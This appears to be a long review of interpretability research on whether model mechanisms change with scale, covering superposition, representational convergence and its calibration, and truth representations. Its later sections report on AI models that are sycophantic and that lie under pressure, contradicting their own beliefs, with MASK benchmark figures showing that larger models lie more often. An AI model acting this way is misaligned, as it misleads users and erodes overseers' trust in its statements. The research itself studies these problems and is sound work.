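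Sarkar and Deka then trained five networks, none wider than the Pythia model, to imitate its predictions, which is called *distillation*. Narrower networks stopped improving at a higher loss, from 0.59 nats at width 1,024 to 1.32 at width 128. Under their theory, features that do not fit account for about 56 percent of the loss at width 128 and almost none of it at width 1,024, where the rest must have another source.

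### Reading features in a crowded network

The same theory predicts that the network with 128 dimensions lost about 25,000 of the 28,665 features, though Sarkar and Deka did not check individual features. Probes trained on this network could still tell whether a text was French, legal or about sports. Across six such properties, probe accuracy differed from that in the original model by 1.3 percentage points on average. Sarkar and Deka explain that hundreds of fine-grained features support each broad property, and that enough of them survive. If the prediction is right, a probe for a broad concept can work equally well in two models whose detailed representations differ enormously, so its success is little evidence that narrower probes will transfer.

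A failed probe is also hard to interpret. For two features packed into one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe explains only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it when they are rare. The information is there, but a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it cannot separate the information from the interference. If a linear probe finds a feature in a large model but not in a small one, the small model may lack the feature or may have packed it more tightly.

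The noise depends on both the network's width and how many features are active. If each active feature has strength 1 and the overlaps are about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the noise in reading one feature is roughly $\sqrt{E/m}$, where $E$ is the number of active features and $m$ is the width. With 200 features active, the noise is 0.44 at width 1,024 and 0.22 at width 4,096, so features are much easier to read in the larger network. But if the larger network also has four times as many features active at once, the noise is 0.44 again. In the measurements on output matrices, the vocabulary stays about the same size as the width grows, so crowding falls almost by construction. Whether it falls for internal features depends on how many more of them a larger model uses, which these measurements do not show.

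Superposition also makes circuits harder to trace. When two features overlap, a weight that connects one of them to a later component also weakly connects the other, even though the second connection serves no computational purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer. Some differences between two models' weights could therefore reflect only which features happen to overlap in each model.

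Differences in packing can also show up in behavior. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks, where adversarial examples have other plausible explanations. Liu and colleagues raise the untested possibility that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in reasoning ability or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards.

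For superposition too, a network's design could matter more than its size. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, because these models run only some of their neurons on each input and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

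## Whether internal representations converge as models grow

Two networks can encode features along different directions and still represent the same inputs as similar. For example, both might place "dog" near "puppy" and far from "truck". A well-known hypothesis holds that networks become more alike in this way as they grow. If so, the convergence would apply to everything a layer represents, whereas a circuit study covers only one task.

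### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ. A photograph and its caption record the same scene in different ways, so a vision model and a language model that both learn well should develop similar representations of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the training data.

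Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more convergence with scale. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a general-purpose model has fewer options. Second, if one representation is best, a large network is more likely to reach it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size, which would keep a large network from using its spare capacity for a needlessly complex one.

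Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

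If networks of every size represented inputs in the same way, that would be evidence that mechanisms change little between sizes. Later layers would receive the same information in the same arrangement, so they could process it in the same way, and a probe trained on one network would need only a translation between two sets of directions to work on another. But the argument from capacity implies that small networks differ from each other and from large ones. Huh and colleagues find it reasonable that a network with 1 million parameters might detect a dog using quite different representations from one with 1 billion. Their hypothesis that representations converge as models grow therefore gives more support for applying lessons from one very large model to the next than for applying lessons from a tiny model to a large one.

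### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers give both networks the same $n$ inputs and compare how the inputs' representations relate to one another within each network. They can't compare activations neuron by neuron, because the networks have different widths and the order of neurons is arbitrary.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the relations between all pairs of inputs. For each network, researchers first subtract the average activation, then compute the inner product of every pair of inputs' activations. The result is a table $K$, called a kernel, with a large positive entry wherever the network represents two inputs alike. CKA compares the two tables entry by entry:

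$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from an overall scale.

*Nearest-neighbor overlap* uses only the closest relations. For each input $i$, researchers list the $k$ nearest other inputs in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and compute the share that appears in both lists:

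$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose one network places six inputs on a line, with a dog at 0, a puppy at 1, a car at 10, a truck at 11, an apple at 20 and a pear at 21. Another network swaps the animals and the vehicles, so the car and truck are at 0 and 1 and the dog and puppy are at 10 and 11. Every input keeps its nearest neighbor, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25 because the groups are arranged differently.

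### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA similarity scores rise with network size even between unrelated networks. With many dimensions and few inputs, random activations make each input similar only to itself and about equally unlike every other input. Two unrelated wide networks share this trivial pattern, and it dominates their score.

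Gröger and colleagues calculate that the chance level of CKA grows in proportion to $d/n$ when $d/n$ is small, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of inputs. For random noise of the same width in both networks, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. The chance level of nearest-neighbor overlap is exactly $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbors compared. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 10$, two random sets of 10 from the 1,023 other inputs share 0.1 members on average, or about 1 percent of the 10. The chance levels for these values of $n$ and $k$ are as follows.

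| Width $d$ | $d/n$ | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

The activations of real networks vary much more along some directions than others, so their chance levels are lower than these. But a researcher who compared raw CKA scores could still mistake extra width for convergence. Neighbor overlap hardly has this problem. At the score of 0.16, two models share an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 for an unrelated pair of layers. Their representations clearly have something in common, but more than eight in ten neighbors differ.

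Depth also inflates the score. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while a 12-layer and a 48-layer network give 576, and with more pairs, a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues show that for $M$ pairs this inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width add up.

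Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. In a comparison of images with captions, they shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Each network's activations stay the same, but any real correspondence disappears. They repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set a threshold $\tau$ that about 95 percent of the shuffled scores do not exceed. The calibrated score is

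$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

If the thresholds equaled the chance levels in the table, a raw CKA of 0.85 would become 0.74 at width 768 and 0.25 at width 4,096.

### What still converges after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both measures. Gröger and colleagues therefore narrowed the claim to the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

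The loss of the CKA trend may partly be a side effect of the calibration. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of a maximum over layers depends on how many directions a model effectively uses. For Meta's first Llama models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layers in advance, the calibrated CKA trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Gröger and colleagues' figures are consistent with this objection. For a version of CKA that already corrects for width, calibration lowered the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, and most of that drop presumably came from the search over layers.

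*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. Neighbor overlap is local and compares identities, while CKA is global and compares magnitudes. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare magnitudes. It finds each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network, and counts the links that two models have in common. This measure also rose with model capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

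They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link or neighbor counted in full only if both models gave it the same relative distance. Otherwise they reduced its weight according to a tolerance, also written $\tau$ but unrelated to the threshold above:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

A 10 percent difference in distance leaves a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, neighbor agreement fell to 86, 39 and 6 percent of its original level, and agreement on the tree fell almost identically. Part of this decline occurs because a smaller $\tau$ is a stricter standard, which always lowers the score. The three figures are roughly what one would get if the distances between shared neighbors differed by about 16 percent on average, which is not a large disagreement. The trend with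 capability is better evidence, because its upward slope flattened as the standard became stricter. Larger models agreed more about which inputs are related, but their agreement about how far apart those inputs are increased much less.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the spanning tree comparison suggests. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models share, so the comparison mostly repeats the local measure. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the number had no established trend with model size.

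One explanation of why models agree more about neighbors than about distances is that they represent the same features with different strengths. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) treats each input as having a small set of attributes, which every good model represents with its own strengths and directions. A dog and a puppy share many attributes, so they are close in any such model, but how close depends on the weight the model gives to age. In support of this, the paper reports that sparse features extracted from two models often matched better than the raw activations did. It also gives another reason for similarity to rise with width, which is that wider networks have less interference between features. That improvement reflects real agreement, however, so it cannot account for the part of the CKA trend that appears just as strongly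 between mismatched images and captions.

In a smaller experiment, *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) found a similar split when comparing one vision model with one sentence model on 1,000 photographs. The two had similar amounts of structure at coarse and fine scales, but their main directions of variation did not correspond. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one random seed and some of the mismatch may come from Sarkar's method. With 100 known pairs, a simple rotation matched images to captions much better than that method did (12.1 percent against 2.2 percent).

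### Small and large models of one family

All these trends come from comparing language models with vision models, so they do not show whether a larger language model keeps the representations of a smaller one. Two language models trained on the same text could share features that no vision model has, and a larger model could lose those features while becoming more similar to vision models.

Direct comparisons within one family are scarcer, and their results vary. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and found them most alike in the middle layers. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, for every pair among 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pairs from the same family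 tended to be more alike than other pairs, but the lowest score was between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Their average score on general text was 0.106, compared with 0.92 for the most similar pair, and their best-matching layers averaged 0.288.

Greater width can raise such scores by chance but not lower them, so it does not explain the low score for Gemma 3. That score might still not indicate a new mechanism, because CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and a few unusually large activations in one of the models could lower the score a lot. Calling this a discontinuity would first require comparing the two sizes by neighbor overlap or running an intervention.

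Comparisons within a model family also need to be calibrated against chance. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed in width but shared their design, data and training objective. The chance threshold for CKA rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88). Raw CKA scores within a family would therefore tend to rise with model size even if the representations were not converging.

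Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models from several families. They ranked pairs of sentences from the web by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs, but about 0.10 for pairs within the smallest neighborhoods (about 0.5 percent of the sentences). The models agreed less about distances between nearby sentences than about distances overall, which looks like the opposite of the Aristotelian pattern.

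The two results are compatible, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement increases with capability. Global agreement can be high and stay flat while local agreement is low and rises. The figure of 0.53 is probably not an artifact of width, since Gröger and colleagues found that correlations between distance rankings have a chance level near zero at any width. The local figure is harder to interpret because the distances between closely grouped sentences differ little, so small errors reorder them and lower the correlation. Agreement also fell from 0.48 to 0.33 when Wu and Khosla moved from varied sentences to groups that shared a grammatical form but had different words. Broad topics seem to account for much of the agreement between models, but a feature that matters for safety may depend on finer distinctions.

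### Similar representations, different computations

Even if a small and a large model arranged their inputs identically at some layer, they could have reached that arrangement by different steps and could use it differently afterward. For example, Clock and Pizza networks both start by placing numbers on a circle, so a similarity score for that layer would be nearly perfect, but they then combine the numbers differently. Retrained copies of one language model are also more alike in their residual streams than in their attention heads.

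*Model stitching*, which Huh and colleagues cite as evidence of convergence, is a stronger test than a similarity score. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the first network's representation. But the first network's own later layers may still use that representation differently.

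Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried to separate what models represent from how they organize it. The study compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion), on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, one set of prompts used the keyword in its proper role and another used it elsewhere, for example in a comment. For each set, Wilam identified the neurons that were active on every prompt. Neurons active only for the proper role count as specific to the concept, and the "concept fraction" is their share of all the neurons active for that role.

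Qwen and DeepSeek largely agreed on which concepts have a high fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but they differed in where and how they processed these concepts. The fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model used roughly the same layers for both languages. For six simple Python concepts, including "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons at layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. A probe or edit aimed at layer 18 based on Qwen's results would therefore miss the peak in DeepSeek.

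Wilam concludes that models share the content of their representations but not the way they organize computation. The evidence for both halves of this claim is indirect. The models agree on which concepts have many specific neurons, but they may still represent any one concept differently. The method records which neurons are active but not how they connect, so it shows differences in location and timing but does not establish a difference in algorithm. Wilam disabled neurons only in Qwen, and only for Python, where four of seven concepts clearly passed the test. Since the two models are almost the same size, the differences must come from something other than scale, such as training data, design or random starting weights.

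Other studies also find shared content alongside different computations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how individual prompts produce the signal a probe reads for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. The circuits differed from prompt to prompt but shared a core, since the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Mahaut and Franzon in which models repeat text in superficially similar ways but through qualitatively different computations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models on 800 problems, refers in its subtitle to models that "Agree on Representations but Disagree on Reasoning".

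Models with different designs sometimes have both similar features and similar circuits. *NinaXander* (2026) describes Wang and colleagues' comparison of a transformer with Mamba, a language-model design without attention heads. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the two were similar, and so was the structure of their induction circuits. But induction is a simple operation with few obvious alternatives, so it is among the operations that two designs are most likely to compute in the same way.

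## The same wrong answer from ignorance and from knowing misstatement

Two models can give the same false answer for different reasons. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The right answer is Intel. The paper then puts the same question in the voice of a longtime loyal AMD user. Suppose a small model and a large one both answer "AMD" to this second version. The small model may lack the fact, while the large one may have it and still give the answer that suits the user.

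Asking each version three times helps to separate the possibilities.

| What is going on | Answers to the neutral question | Answers after the AMD remark |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact and gives it | Intel, Intel, Intel | Intel, Intel, Intel |
| The model has the fact wrong | AMD, AMD, AMD | AMD, AMD, AMD |
| The model guesses | Fairchild, Intel, IBM | AMD, Qualcomm, Nvidia |
| The model has the fact and misstates it | Intel, Intel, Intel | AMD, AMD, AMD |

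The models in the second and fourth rows use different mechanisms by the working criterion, because they behave differently on a new input, the neutral question. The case is harder when a large model has the fact but answers "AMD" to the neutral question too. Its outputs then match the mistaken small model's on both versions of the question, and only its activations could show the difference.

### Four kinds of false answer

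An *error* is a false answer from a model that has no correct belief about the matter, either because it never learned the fact or because it learned it incorrectly.

*Imitation of a common falsehood* occurs when a model gives a false answer because people often write it. Training rewards this directly, since the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of human text, true or not. The same model may also have learned the correct fact from other texts.

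*Sycophancy* is putting agreement with a user ahead of truth. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral on a matter of taste or judgment and then endorses the user's view.

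*Lying* has the strictest definition of the four. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a statement $S$ that differs from the belief $B$, with the intent that someone accept $S$ as true. Inaccuracy means that $B$ is false. Factual sycophancy is therefore a lie if the model still believes its earlier correction, but not if the user's objection changed its belief.

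These definitions depend on what it means for a model to believe or know something. The weakest sense is behavioral. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure to deceive and it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. A stronger sense requires an internal representation, so that a probe can read from the activations whether a statement is true. The strongest also requires that altering this representation changes the answer. None of these senses implies that the model is conscious.

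All three senses of belief also share a weakness. A model learns facts from text, so its representation of "true" may be a representation of "what most texts assert". If most texts repeat a misconception, a model could believe it in all three senses, and repeating it would then be an error. This blurs the line between error and imitation.

An accuracy score compares a model's statements with the facts and ignores its beliefs. Take a test of yes-or-no questions. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the model's belief is correct and $l$ the rate at which it states the opposite of what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Its score is

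$$a(1-l) + (1-a)\,l.$$

A small model that believes the right answer 60 percent of the time and never misstates its belief scores 60 percent. A large model that believes the right answer 90 percent of the time and misstates its belief in 37.5 percent of cases also scores 60 percent, counting the cases where it misstates a false belief and so gives the right answer. More training on facts might help the first model but would do little for the second.

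### A truthfulness score that fell and then rose

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2021 to measure how often models repeat plausible misinformation. Larger models did worse on it at first. Ren and colleagues attribute this to larger models repeating misconceptions more often, and report that the trend later reversed with even larger models.

So two models on opposite sides of the low point can have the same score for different reasons. The smaller may not have learned the misconception, while the larger may have learned both the misconception and the correction. The rise in scores past the low point is not evidence that models become more honest. Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks of this kind mostly measure accuracy, though developers often present them as tests of honesty, so a model can improve on them just by knowing more.

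Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a much stronger claim about the same benchmark. The paper compares TruthfulQA scores with scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion that Amin uses to represent reasoning. Between two neighboring sizes in a family, it defines the coupling as

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}}.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that truthfulness fell as reasoning improved. Amin reports that $\gamma$ changes from negative to positive at a critical size, which ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in the Falcon family, and that the loss curve does not show the change. If that were right, ordinary measures would miss a change of regime between model sizes.

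The evidence is much weaker than the claim. The correlation of −0.989 comes from only eight Pythia models. Each score changes fairly steadily with size, which alone can produce a nearly perfect correlation, as with the routing measures in OLMoE. A nearly perfect negative correlation over the whole family is also hard to reconcile with a reversal within it. Amin puts Pythia's critical size at 3.5 billion parameters, but the uncertainty range is 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. The data therefore hardly show that Pythia crosses over at all.

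Amin explains the negative correlation by arguing that narrow models cannot express reasoning and truthfulness at once. The main support is that the correlation becomes strongly positive in all five families tested when both scores are divided by the model's width. But the division alone can produce a positive correlation. Suppose that, as width grows tenfold, the HellaSwag score rises from 30 to 70 percent and the TruthfulQA score falls from 30 to 20 percent. After the division, the scores fall from 30 to 7 and from 30 to 2, so they now fall together. Amin concedes that dividing by a shared growing number can have this effect and offers a separate test, in which a wider output layer raised an internal measure of coupling. But that test was run on one model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. The internal measure is also weak, because it compares average activations on two sets of prompts, and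 such averages tend to point in similar directions whatever the prompts are about.

The independent confirmation is partly circular. TruthfulQA scores were the same, 31.1 percent, in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which gives a coupling of exactly zero. Amin treats this as a successful prediction, but used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the boundary. The positive correlation that Amin reports among the largest models is between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark, neither of which measures truthfulness. The analysis still supports a modest and useful finding, that the size at which TruthfulQA scores stop falling varies a lot between model families and probably depends on training data. Despite the title, the main analysis does not measure lying, because it never compares a model's statements with its beliefs.

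### Statements under pressure, compared with beliefs

The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. Each of its 1,500 examples first gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. For most examples, Ren and colleagues then remove the pressure and test the model's belief about the same proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. They ask neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another AI model extracts the position from each answer, and a program compares the positions. A clear statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not.

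Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87 percent with the accuracy of a model's beliefs and −60 percent with its honesty, which they scored as the share of examples without a lie. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs and to contradict them more often. The study includes no models released after February 2025.

Part of the trend arises because small models have fewer beliefs to contradict, as is visible in the seven Qwen2.5 models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out examples on which a model was evasive or had no belief.

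| Parameters | Accurate beliefs | Honest answers | Lies | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

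The rate of lying rises by 34 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, more than tripling. If the share in the last column had stayed at 49 percent, the rate would still have risen by about 20 points, because the largest model has a belief and takes a clear position far more often. The other 14 points reflect a greater tendency to contradict a belief under pressure.

Even the smallest model's 15 percent may be chance rather than deliberate lying. A model that answered yes-or-no propositions at random would contradict its belief half the time, which is almost exactly how often the smallest model does. The benchmark can't distinguish random contradictions from deliberate ones, because Ren and colleagues rely on the prompts to supply the intent to mislead and don't test for it in the model. At 72 billion parameters, 68 percent is too far from half for chance to explain. What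 the benchmark counts as lies may therefore be noise in a small model and something systematic in a large one, with a gradual change in between.

Ren and colleagues made their own correction by leaving out only the examples on which a model had no belief, which weakened the negative trend but did not eliminate it. They also tried a stricter rule, under which a model counts as lying on an example if it lies in any of ten attempts. With both changes, they found no correlation between compute and honesty. The safest conclusion is that scale did not make these models more honest.

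Size was not the only influence on lying. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lied on 43.5 percent of examples and the 405-billion-parameter version on 28.0 percent, although their beliefs were about equally accurate. Ren and colleagues suspect that such differences come from design decisions and later training.

They also checked the automatic labels against their own judgments on 150 examples, and the two matched 86 percent of the time. When they asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true, its answers agreed with the benchmark in 84 percent of cases.

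### Measures that point the other way

Wu and colleagues found that larger models tended to deceive less in tests that gave them no reason to deceive. Each problem lists facts such as "Brenda can contact Brandon" and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last through the others. In some problems one link is missing, so the right answer is no. A follow-up question is about a shorter stretch of the same chain that includes the gap. A model that answers yes for the long chain but no for the short one has contradicted itself, which raises its *deceptive behavior* score. A second score, for *deceptive intention*, compares accuracy on complete and broken chains to detect a consistent tendency to invent links or deny them.

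Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, because a model can contradict itself by guessing on hard problems and can lean one way because of a systematic error. They regard two high scores together as strong evidence. But a model could lose track in a chain of 40 names and then assume that the chain is complete. It would do well on complete chains, badly on broken ones, and answer the short follow-up correctly. Both scores would be high, though the model had misrepresented nothing. Larger models can follow longer chains, so their scores could fall with no change in honesty.

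The trend is also statistically weak. It rests on the eight open models with published sizes that Wu and colleagues tested, which range from 8 to 685 billion parameters. Size explained 34 percent of the variation in one score and 36 percent in the other, a correlation of about −0.6. That is as strong as the MASK correlation between compute and honesty but in the opposite direction, with larger models being more honest. With eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong more than one time in ten. MASK deserves more weight because it has more models and establishes their beliefs more directly.

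In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis when doing so would lose you a raise. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters preferred the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer immediately. They chose it more often after writing out some reasoning, across sizes and families. Rewording the question or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones.

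Yuan and colleagues measured which option a model recommends and did not compare its statements with its beliefs, so their result does not contradict MASK. But it suggests that comparing honesty across model sizes could give different results if the models were allowed to reason first.

### Truth as a direction

If a large model has learned a fact but states the opposite, its activations might still show that the statement is false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a signal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and recorded the residual stream at the end of each one. Their simplest probe is a direction, calculated as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

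The three model sizes arranged statements about numbers differently. The smallest grouped them by superficial properties, such as whether they contained "eighty". The middle one separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for statements with "larger than" and statements with "smaller than". The largest separated true from false in the same direction for both kinds.

A representation of something simpler than truth could produce the middle pattern. If a model only marks whether the first number is bigger, the mark would track truth in "larger than" statements and falsehood in "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark give a similar example for cities, where a feature for close association, such as that between Beijing and China, would track truth in "is in" statements and falsehood in "is not in" statements. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements in the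 13-billion-parameter model would probably label true "smaller than" statements false and false ones true.

Probes also carried over to new topics better in larger models. In the two larger ones, probes trained on both kinds of number statement classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy. The probes weren't just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on statements like this, where the more probable text tends to be false.

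The direction also affected the output. Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then measured how far the model's verdict moved, where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete reversal. With a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations, the effects on false and true statements about Spanish words were similar in the two sizes, at 0.85 and 0.97 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 and 0.95 in the largest.

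Marks and Tegmark tested one model at each of three sizes, which is too few to tell whether the shift toward a general notion of truth is sudden. A similar shift happens across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles later on, and along a common direction after that. A larger model may therefore get further along the same sequence, in which case the smaller model's representation would be an unfinished version of the larger one's. Marks and Tegmark caution that they studied only one model family and that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

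### Facts first, truth later

A network can store facts without representing whether statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained tiny transformers on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes were correct in 99 percent of the sequences and random in the rest.

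The network can use the first pair to predict the second. If it recognizes that "capital of France, Rome" is false, it should expect the next attribute to be random too. The most that this can lower the loss on the last item, when there are very many attributes, is

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of true sequences. The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. Real text offers a similar but weaker incentive. In a collection of news articles with labels for factuality, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

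The networks memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and this ability appeared abruptly. By then the network had learned roughly opposite vectors for each subject and its correct attribute. The attention head averages the two vectors, so they cancel if the attribute is correct and leave a longer vector if it is wrong. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length. After a true pair, this amplifies the rest of the signal and makes the following prediction more confident. In these networks, a linear probe worked only on activations after the rescaling.

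Before the second stage, a network predicts the correct second attribute whether the first was true or false. Afterward, because it represents truth, it lowers the probability of the correct attribute when the first was false. Ravfogel and colleagues found a related effect in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The correct completion of a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after false sentences in the prompt than after true ones, and shifting the activations in one layer toward those of true statements raised that probability again. Larger models could come to repeat misconceptions partly by recognizing the kind of text in which people make false claims.

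Ravfogel and colleagues consider it unlikely that real language models use exactly this mechanism. In their setting, "true" means only "the attribute that usually goes with this subject". The two stages occur during training and appeared in the same order in networks with different numbers of layers, so they are not evidence about size. Still, they add a possibility to the hard case, since a wrong answer can come from a network that lacks the fact, one that has the fact but no representation of truth, or one that has both.

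### A signal that small models already have

If small models were ignorant and large ones knew better, the internal signs of knowing should appear only above some size. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for these signs in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user stated an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" The other set used different trivia and asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's average output changed between right and wrong answers, and ranked the heads separately for the two tasks.

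Many of the same heads ranked near the top of both lists. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ on each list, which would share about one head by chance. They shared 40 to 87 percent, with no obvious relationship to model size. The overlap was highest in Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (13 of 15 heads) and lowest in Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion (16 of 40). In Qwen2.5 it was 58 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and 67 percent at 72 billion.

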